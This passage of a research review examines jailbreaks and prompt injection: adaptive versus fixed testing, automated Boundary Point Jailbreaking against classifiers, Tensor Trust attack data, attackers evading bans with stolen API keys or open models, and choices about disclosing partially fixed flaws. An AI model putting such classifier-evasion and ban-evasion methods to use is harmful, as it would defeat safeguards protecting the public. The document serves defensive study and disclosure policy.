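| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| An attack using misleading instructions | Up to 84% | 10–14% |
| An elaborate code | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varied widely |

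Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026, succeeded against the classifier. In the bounty, by contrast, people made 198,000 attempts on the production system and found one serious vulnerability. The two tests differ in their questions and measures, but together they suggest that a classifier can withstand extensive human effort and still fail against a capable automated search. The automated test covered only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed the search and closed the account.

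Most of the other jailbreaks still preserved much of the model's ability but no longer got past the classifier. Anthropic's fixes had therefore made most of the collection useless for these requests, and its remaining value to attackers came from the few jailbreaks that still worked.

These findings are limited because all the models came from one company, and because the researchers assumed that a jailbreak which preserves performance on harmless questions would do the same on harmful ones. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to do by itself, the average loss was 40%. But the strongest jailbreak in OpenAI's own search barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on long cybersecurity tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. This conclusion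 goes against Anthropic's interests, since the company could more easily argue that its models are safe if jailbreaks badly degraded their performance.

### Repeated attack and repair in software

In a comparable experiment on software, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents repair vulnerable programs, taking turns with other agents that attacked them. The attacking agent could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

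That score exaggerates how often an attacker got around a working repair, because the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or no longer did its job. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. A more useful measurement covers 524 periods in which the original attack had stopped working and the code stayed the same. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other attack still succeeded. Some of these periods captured unfinished work, so the figure isn't the failure rate of final repairs.

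The defending agents also judged their own repairs poorly. In 12 cases, an agent declared a repair complete and the researchers had a score for it. Nine of those repairs scored below full marks on external tests.

Software patches are only loosely comparable to jailbreak fixes, because an attacker who reads a patch learns exactly what the defender changed, while someone attacking a commercial model sees only answers and refusals. In both cases, though, retrying the original attack was a weak test of the repair.

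### Why fixed and adaptive tests disagree

A fixed test measures how a defence performs across a list of attacks, while an adaptive test measures the best attack someone can find. A low average success rate gives little protection against someone who can search for an attack that works and reuse it. In FAR.AI's results for Gemini, only 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal. But an attacker who tries combinations at random needs about 56 attempts on average to find one, and can then use it for request after request.

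Developers can also adjust a defence until it blocks every attack on a fixed list, and testing against the list then provides little evidence about other attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep their attacks secret partly for this reason. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then with 11 known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have learned to recognise and refuse requests that look like typical jailbreaks. That would help against familiar jailbreaks, but it could fail against a new one that looks different, and it might also block harmless requests in the same format.

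Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a model or checking that an old jailbreak hasn't started working again. They are easy to run and repeat, while the result of an adaptive test depends on the skill, time and access of the people who run it. A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence for a defence than a failed set of fixed attacks, but only against attackers who put in no more effort than the testers did.

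A fixed list of attacks simulates an attacker who never changes method, and an adaptive test simulates one who keeps trying until the budget runs out. Real attackers differ in skill and patience, and many may never hear of the method that would have worked. The experiments don't measure what these attackers choose to do, so they can't produce a displacement ratio. Bounties reward people for persisting with one model, whereas a criminal whose request is refused can give up, wait for someone to publish a new jailbreak, or spend $58 finding one for Grok.

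## Observation: what attackers do after a defence changes

The most detailed public record of attackers facing changed defences comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players break into each other's accounts by writing text to a language model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 in *What Victims Take Away*. After players changed their defences, similar attacks succeeded less than half as often, but still worked more than one time in five. Nobody appears to have published a comparable record for a commercial model.

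### How the game works

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues built a game to study prompt injection, which they describe in *Tensor Trust* (2023). In the game, a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The player writes instructions telling the model to say "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code. An attacker, who can't see these instructions, submits text that the game inserts among them. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward. Players can read every attack on their account in full, see whether it worked, and rewrite their instructions.

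The record is useful even though it covers prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones and, from late July 2023 onward, the dates of defence changes. About 416,000 of its entries are attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest are tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Players often edited an attack instead of copying it exactly, so Chen and colleagues grouped the texts into families by wording. They split each text into overlapping sequences of five characters. The similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two texts with 100 sequences each and 75 in common would score 75 ÷ 125, or 0.6, the minimum for belonging to the same family. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions checked 130 pairs from within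 families and judged that 98% used the same technique.

### Success against repaired accounts

The researchers identified 12,531 breaches, each the first time a family of attacks broke into a particular account. In 27% of cases the owner returned to the game within a week. Of these owners, 78% changed their defence, nearly always by rewriting the instructions.

After a breach, further attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time until the defence was changed, and 22% of the time afterwards. Over the same periods, those families' success rate against other players went from 25% to 26%. The breached accounts had therefore been about twice as vulnerable to these attacks as other accounts, and the changes brought them down to roughly the normal level.

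Those averages combine different breaches before and after the change. Owners often acted within hours, so there were only 913 attacks in the first period, compared with 9,907 in the second. A fairer comparison uses the 203 breaches in which the same family attacked both the repaired account and other accounts, before and after the change. In these breaches, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the repaired account than against the others (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2).

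The sample is narrow. Five families account for 45% of the weight, although leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 22.1 and 29.5 points. The families were also unusually popular, so the result may not hold for rarer attacks. Because attackers chose whether to come back, the later attempts may come from a different mix of people. In accounts whose owners changed nothing, later attacks from the breaching family still succeeded 55% of the time, so the attacks do not seem to have stopped working on their own.

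### How far the repairs reached

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of a family. The second column shows how many sequences two texts of 100 sequences each would need to share to count as the same family under each definition.

| Minimum similarity | Shared sequences out of 100 | Fall in success relative to other defenders | 95% interval | Breaches compared |
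|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100 | 47.4 points | 35.9 to 60.9 | 126 |
| 0.8 | 89 | 37.8 points | 26.9 to 50.1 | 169 |
| 0.6 (main definition) | 75 | 24.5 points | 13.3 to 36.2 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 16.5 points | 6.2 to 29.0 | 193 |

The repairs had the largest effect on the exact text used in the breach, and the effect shrank as the definition of the attack family widened. Partial fixes would produce this pattern. The intervals of adjacent rows overlap, so the difference between any two could be chance, but the intervals of the first and last rows do not overlap. Each definition also produces its own set of breaches, so the rows do not cover the same accounts.

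Part of the pattern may have another explanation. In the simple averages, success with the identical text fell from 86% to 36%, and success with the whole family fell from 52% to 22%. Both are relative reductions of about 58%. A wider family includes more attacks that rarely worked to begin with, so its success rate starts lower and has fewer percentage points to lose. The repairs may therefore have worked better against the reworded versions than the table suggests.

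### Persistence and copying

Attackers who failed often succeeded soon afterwards with a different attack. The best evidence comes from near-misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but added more words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. After 5,573 (58%) of the 9,621 near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour. The successful attack repeated the near-miss text in only 22 of those cases.

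The next attempt took these attackers little effort. But an attacker who nearly succeeded has more reason to continue than one who got a flat refusal, and a break-in that followed three near-misses would count three times. The figures also don't separate new techniques from small edits. Most importantly, they describe what attackers did after a failed attempt, whether or not the defender had changed anything.

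Repairing one account did not protect the others, and victims helped to spread the attacks. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. The rate was 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players but had never reached the player. Players had received the text before first using it in 8.9% of all attacks, but in 23.2% of successful break-ins.

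Most of this copying came from players who were already attacking heavily. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them than one that had failed. For players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used a text they had received for their first attack.

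The 10.0% figure has no direct equivalent among AI developers, because they do not attack each other with the jailbreaks they receive. A closer parallel is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. When one company blocks it, people who have seen it work can still try it on the others. This is also a reason to be careful about how much of an attack to publish.

### Limits of the game as evidence

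The players competed for virtual money and had little to lose. The models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded the account in 78% of attacks on other players, and early Claude and Google models guarded it in most of the rest. Players typically repaired a defence by writing new instructions, so commercial safeguards, which combine several layers, could hold up better. However, people who want to commit a serious crime may try harder than people playing a game.

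Because families are defined by wording, an attacker who appears to have switched families may only have reworded the old attack. The research assistant examined 30 pairs of texts that the main definition placed in different families but the loosest definition would have put together. In 73% of the pairs, both texts used the same technique.

The study also does not directly measure displacement between techniques. Calculating a displacement ratio would require counting the successful attacks from other families on each repaired account, before and after the change. Without those counts, readers can't rule out that a repaired account kept losing just as much money to different attacks. The records are public and include the time, text and result of each attack, so other researchers could attempt the calculation.

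Toyer and colleagues did track techniques, but only across the game as a whole. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach changed from simple direct requests to a role-play attack, then to an attack that exploited a rare word the model handled badly. Defenders may have blocked the earlier techniques, or players may have found something better and copied it. Toyer and colleagues emphasise copying. They saw players combine ideas from attacks that had worked against their own accounts. Leading players also reused attacks against lower-ranked accounts with weak defences, evidently because some preferred easier targets to new methods. The researchers restricted such attacks to encourage more variety.

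### Jailbreak prompts tracked over time

Researchers have collected jailbreak prompts for commercial models since 2023, recording when prompts appeared and where they spread. To show how attackers respond to a fix, these collections would also have to include the date a provider blocked each prompt and the same users' behaviour before and after that date.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) traces groups of similar prompts across online communities. Most groups appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some people on Discord asked others not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection, apparently because they expected providers to block any prompt that became widely known. A public collection will tend to miss these private prompts, including any that attackers turn to after a fix.

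Discord was also the first source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks in *PromptTrend* (2025), a project that monitors online communities for new attacks. In its tests, 2.8% of attacks from Discord succeeded, compared with 2.1% from Reddit and 1.3% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The rates could be this low because providers had already blocked the prompts, or because the prompts had never worked well. Success rates from the day each prompt first appeared would help show which explanation is right.

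The dates of attacks can also be uncertain. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a collection of prompts for testing whether filters can keep up as attacks change. It uses users' votes on the website JailbreakChat to estimate when some prompts were most popular. The researchers removed 18 other jailbreaks because their dates conflicted with this timeline. Such a collection can be used to test a filter on newer attacks than those it was trained on, but a decline in a prompt's popularity isn't enough to tell whether a provider blocked it or users lost interest.

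*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, a 2025 study of real conversations, gives some evidence that attackers do not respond to fixes with increasingly elaborate jailbreaks. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The complexity of users' strategies stayed about the same over time, while the models' answers became less toxic.

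This is a useful check on the idea that every fix provokes a more sophisticated attack, but it provides little evidence about displacement, because an attacker can replace one simple prompt with another that is equally simple. The decline in toxic answers is encouraging, though it could come from better safeguards, different users or different requests. The study also predates the automated search that AISI introduced in 2026, which does not depend on a person's ability to write elaborate prompts.

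The security company Sangfor, which sells a filter that screens requests and answers for other companies' models, has a closer view of attacks on a working product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Sangfor employees, describes a system that monitors live traffic for harmful content the filter misses, generates training examples and updates the filter. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. This is about as fast as the daily retraining Clymer and colleagues assumed in their safety case.

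In two months, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over, whereas the manual process had handled only three or four a month. The increase may reflect the company's greater capacity to process threats rather than attackers changing methods faster. Some of the threats were new subjects rather than new jailbreaks, and staff also gathered techniques from research papers and their own tests. The results measure how well an updated filter catches the threat that prompted the update, not whether the same people then returned with another method.

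### What users did after a refusal or a ban

Developers can see some of this behaviour in their own logs, and their misuse reports describe individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually clear one. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was evidently the same campaign. OpenAI then found social media posts that matched the description.

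The refusal did not stop the operation, but it is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports described a much larger programme that involved hundreds of people and ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on the operators' own computers. The user's request already contained a six-part plan, so the operators may not have needed a model to finish it. The campaign had little visible effect. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed image it found on the art site Pixiv had 108.

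Other users stayed with the same model but changed their requests. OpenAI reports that after a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests failed, the developer used several accounts to ask for components with less obvious purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal probably reduced the harm, because the original request was meant to get security forces to act against specific people.

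An operation can also return after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after the company had disrupted it. This time it used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video models.

These cases show that some attackers adapt, but not how many. Investigators have nothing to report about someone who gives up after a refusal, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The refusals and bans also applied only to particular requests or accounts. None of these examples follows a group of attackers before and after a new safeguard.

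Larger samples have the same gap. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling. That figure covers only activity before the bans. To measure displacement, Anthropic would also have to know whether the account holders opened new accounts, switched to another provider or stopped, and it can see only the first of these in its own logs.

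The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 provides only a weak natural experiment. The original version had been public for only three days, so even complete logs would give a very short "before" period. The publicity around the withdrawal could also have changed who tried to misuse the model afterwards.

### Other providers, stolen accounts and open models

Attackers use more than one AI provider. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic flagged an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted. The actor might have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or used both from the start. Another group used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI's 2026 report describes attackers using different models at different stages of their work. Using several models makes it easier to switch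 when one refuses, but it doesn't show that an attacker switched.

In the cyber cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may have pushed attackers towards the less protected models, but timing could also explain the difference. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of those nine months.

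Stolen access gives attackers a way around bans. Criminals collect API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, and use or resell them. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the activity blended in with that of real customers. Members of a criminal group switched their attacks to a victim's keys as soon as they had them. Anthropic says stolen keys appeal to attackers because they provide free computing power and cover, and can be resold, so the group may have switched even if nobody had blocked it. Still, closing one account achieves less when the attacker already has access to another.

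One Russian-speaking actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt failed, though the actor did obtain stolen keys to models already on sale. The limits on access to the unreleased model seem to have worked, even against an attacker who kept changing methods.

An attacker who wants to avoid providers altogether can download an open model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents a growing group of developers who remove models' safeguards and share the results on public sites. Some of these models are already part of tools for generating malware. Sokhansanj (2025), cited there, profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The models are therefore easy to find, but download counts would not show how many users turned to them after a commercial model refused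 their requests. An open model may also be too weak for the most demanding work.

If blocked attackers were moving elsewhere in large numbers, there might be signs of it on criminal forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of open cybercrime forums up to mid-2026, found no evidence that generative AI had caused major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. Its researchers would have expected useful discoveries to produce a market in tools or services on the forums. Anthropic did find a market in stolen and resold access to models, but its cases come from people it caught using AI. The forum study could not cover invitation-only groups, and some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. When an AI model is blocked, many of the people still on the open forums may be most likely to return to whatever they used before.

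## Deciding what to publish when the fix is incomplete

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher normally publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. A partial fix leaves room to argue about whether a fix exists at all, and the developer may have nothing better to offer for years. The researcher then has five main choices:

- publish in full, including prompts or code that others can run
- describe the class of attack without working examples
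- tell only the affected developers and governments
- extend the embargo to a new date
- stay silent

Researchers can combine these approaches, for example by giving developers the full method and the public a general description. Someone who has signed an open-ended confidentiality agreement may have to stay silent unless the company consents.

### What researchers have decided

AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, in February 2026 without expecting a complete fix. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) write in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that they told the affected companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, at least six weeks beforehand. Six weeks is close to CERT/CC's 45 days and less than half of Project Zero's 90. Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI and were working on mitigations when the paper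 came out.

The paper explains the central idea and outlines the algorithm, but Davies and colleagues withheld the code, the attack texts and some of the refinements that made the method efficient. To test whether this was enough, they watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help.

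Halawi and colleagues published more in 2024, describing their disguised fine-tuning attack in detail and including sample training data. They wanted to show how hard fine-tuning services are to defend and to encourage better testing before companies release them. Few readers could have tried the attack while OpenAI restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning, but by January 2025 outside researchers could fine-tune the newer GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the attack would have worked on that model. A researcher who publishes because access is restricted is relying on the provider not to reopen it before building a better defence.

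A post on the forum LessWrong, *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, reveals much less about the method than about which models are vulnerable. Its author found a universal jailbreak combining known techniques in September 2025, began reporting it privately that month wherever a reporting channel existed, and published a general description at least ten months later. The post withholds the prompt and refers to its parts by number, but gives results for 23 models. Recent Claude models resisted every attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of 29 harmful cyber requests in one setting.

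MLCommons, the organisation behind the jailbreak benchmark for open models, made nearly the opposite choice about results. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each type of harmful content, they considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
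- whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials
- how skilled the people likely to act on it are

They published an overall grade for each model but pooled the results for each type of harm across all eight models. Readers can learn that attacks made the models more likely to help with indiscriminate weapons, but not which model helped most. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions.

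Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks, publishes short descriptions of some and sells early access to the rest. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. Customers can see reports hundreds of days before the public does. Early access could help companies defend their products, but selling it also gives 0DIN a commercial reason to keep reports hidden for longer than a repair requires. The risk of selling early access depends partly on how carefully 0DIN vets its customers.

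The jailbreaker Pliny has published some jailbreaks and chosen to withhold another. In August 2025 Pliny posted jailbreaks of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models on X, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks in them, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The models were open, so OpenAI could not have repaired copies people had already downloaded. In July 2026 Pliny said that a method affecting all the major models would stay private. There appears to be no public account of what followed, so outsiders can't tell whether Pliny reported the method to any developer or whether any developer fixed it.

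### The case for publishing

The argument for publishing has four premises: the flaw exists anyway, others will find it, users need to know, and publicity speeds repair.

Publishing a flaw doesn't create it, which is a good reason to tell people about the flaw but not to give them a working prompt. Davies and colleagues go further and argue that their attack exploits basic properties of classifiers and that developers can't simply patch it. But an existing flaw may still be very hard to use. A researcher needed weeks to reproduce AISI's attack, whereas anyone can paste a working prompt in seconds.

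Some evidence suggests that others will find the same method. The LessWrong author's jailbreak slightly predates one that Pliny developed independently with similar techniques, and the Linux embargo ended within hours because other people had found the same class of flaw. Davies and colleagues think that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring ideas like theirs, but they give no example. The most skilled people are also the most likely to rediscover a difficult method, while publishing it in full gives it to people who would never have found it. Independent discovery is therefore a stronger argument against long secrecy than for releasing working examples.

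Whether users need to know about a flaw depends on what they can do about it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can't repair its safeguards, but a company that builds its own filter can, and AISI's paper offers it practical advice. AISI ran its attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, using about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, which cost $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost $210. Many of those queries set off flags, so a provider that looks for patterns across requests has a good chance of noticing the attack, even if it can't recognise each harmful request. A defender can look for these patterns without seeing an attack text.

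Buyers and policymakers, by contrast, need a fair idea of which models are weak. The LessWrong post provides this, but it shows attackers which models to target. A wrong ranking could also send customers to a less safe product. Maple and colleagues' automated judge still makes too many mistakes, so they decided not to publish each model's results by type of harm until they can give reliable margins of error.

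The evidence that publicity speeds up fixes is mixed. UK AISI reports that both companies had developed specific mitigations by the time it published. Expecting a paper may have hurried them, but a private report with a date attached would have created the same expectation.

Publicity can also lead to a narrow fix. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes a published attack on the programming language Ruby that linked several pieces of existing code. The maintainers changed enough pieces to break that attack and left the others, which the researcher Luke Jahnke then used in a new one. A private report might have led to the same mistake, but a developer under public pressure has a strong reason to block the example everyone is trying, and for jailbreaks, blocking the known example is often the easiest part of the fix.

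### The case for withholding

People who favour withholding argue that nobody can undo publication, that the worst outcome should count most, that secrecy gives developers time, and that those who need the details can get them privately.

The first of these is hard to dispute, and it favours waiting when a researcher is unsure. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If attackers already have the method, secrecy leaves other companies undefended, and nobody can reverse the attacks that happen in the meantime. A researcher can reconsider a decision to wait only until someone else publishes.

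Judging a flaw by its worst realistic harm is sensible for a jailbreak that might help someone make a biological weapon. Applied without limits, this standard would prevent almost any publication, because people can imagine a terrible use for most flaws. MLCommons avoids this by asking specific questions about each type of content, and it doesn't always conclude that results should stay secret. It gave child sexual exploitation the same scrutiny as indiscriminate weapons. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for weapons, but it expects to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to abuse.

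Keeping a flaw secret helps only if the developer uses the time to work on it. A conventional embargo lasts until the patch is ready, but a weakness in how classifiers work may never have a patch, so the embargo could last forever. Zhu and colleagues found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking still got past Anthropic's classifier when tested without account monitoring, so a researcher shouldn't wait for the classifier to become immune before publishing.

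Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current confidentiality agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Their main evidence is that the agreements cover even resolved jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks them why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong". When a fix is partial, a company has an innocent reason to keep the prompt and the details of the method secret, since a resolved jailbreak can show an attacker where to look for a similar one. But an attacker could do little with figures on how many serious jailbreaks a company received, how severe they were or how long it took to respond, so a company that keeps those secret is mostly protecting itself.

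Private warnings work well when the researcher knows whom to warn and the recipients respond. They miss smaller companies that run their own filters, and anyone using a downloaded model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to make explicit exceptions for governments and other affected companies. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products as a warning of what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its promises to them. That case involved ordinary software, but a similar dispute over a jailbreak could leave the developer with less control over which details become public.

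### Describing a technique without its text

Publishing a description of an attack while keeping its text private would meet many of these objections, but nobody has properly tested how much misuse this prevents. The idea has some support from the game Tensor Trust, where players reused attacks that had beaten them. They copied the text exactly in 64% of cases and changed only capital letters or spacing in the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a security tool could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without showing the full attack. They present this as a hypothesis and note that a summary might still teach the technique or slow down repairs.

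One of their results suggests that a hint can be enough to prompt new attempts. Players rarely copied a near-miss, an attack that almost worked. But they were 2.2 percentage points more likely to try a related text after a near-miss than after an ordinary failure, close to the 2.6-point increase after a successful attack. A near-miss gives a player much more information than a written summary does, so this is only indirect evidence that descriptions lead to new attacks.

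Chen and colleagues also suggest releasing the text only after the target has changed its defence. In the game, this might have prevented a minority of the reuse. When a player both changed a defence and used the attack on someone else within a week, the reuse came first in only 29% of cases.

The trade-off between repair and reuse is easier to manage for jailbreaks than it was in the game, where the player who needed the text to repair an account could also use it to attack. With a commercial model, the researcher can send the full text to the developer and publish only a description. The main question is then how much the description gives away. AISI's check is a good way to find out: capable people who haven't seen the attack try to rebuild it from the draft. If they succeed in an afternoon, the description contains too much. This check would test the LessWrong author's worry that the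 post might let someone reconstruct the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two companies. The first company trains a new classifier, and the researcher tests it with 100 variants the company has never seen. The classifier blocks 90 of them. The second company hasn't replied after 45 days, and all 100 variants work on its model.

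At the first company, an attacker who picked variants at random would need 10 tries on average and would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20. The partial fix is useful protection if the company closes accounts after a few blocked attempts. But the attacker can go to the second company and succeed on the first try, so the decision about what to publish depends mostly on how to get the second company to act.

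The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that 200 people would copy a working prompt, that ten could rebuild the method from a general description, and that one person discovers it independently every 30 days. The last column adds up the days each of these people could use the method at the second company before that company is safe.

| Choice | Days until the second company fixes the flaw | Person-days of possible misuse |
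|---|---|---|
| Publish the working prompt | 10 | 2,000 |
| Describe the class now | 30 | 300 |
| Extend the embargo while CERT/CC or a government contacts the company, and it responds | 60 | 30 |
| Do the same for 60 days without success, then describe the class | 90 | 390 |
| Stay silent | 180 | 450 |

Publishing the full method gets the flaw fixed fastest but has the worst result. It would be better than publishing a general description only if it made the company fix the flaw in less than a day and a half. A general description is better than publishing nothing only if fewer than 15 people can rebuild the method from it, so it is worth testing the draft on colleagues first.

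Contacting the company through someone with more authority is best if it works. If it doesn't, the researcher loses some time but still does slightly better than by staying silent. With these numbers, the researcher should ask CERT/CC or a government for help, set a date 60 days away, tell both companies what will happen on that date, and then describe the class if the second company still hasn't acted.

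Different numbers could change the order. If independent discoveries came every five days, waiting would do much more harm. The table also counts every day of use equally, which is wrong for a jailbreak that helps with weapons. One capable and malicious reader may then matter more than 200 curious ones, so the researcher might reasonably keep even the general description private for longer and rely on governments to press the company. But if the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's draft severity scale, publishing the prompt would do little harm.

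The eventual advisory should say that the first company's fix "blocked 90 of 100 new variants" and give the date of the test. That wording is accurate and lets other researchers check whether the figure has improved, whereas "fixed" would be misleading. The advisory should probably also name the second company, because its customers would otherwise have no warning and anyone able to rebuild the method could try it on every major model within hours. The researcher should send the ten variants that still work to the first company and leave them out of the advisory.
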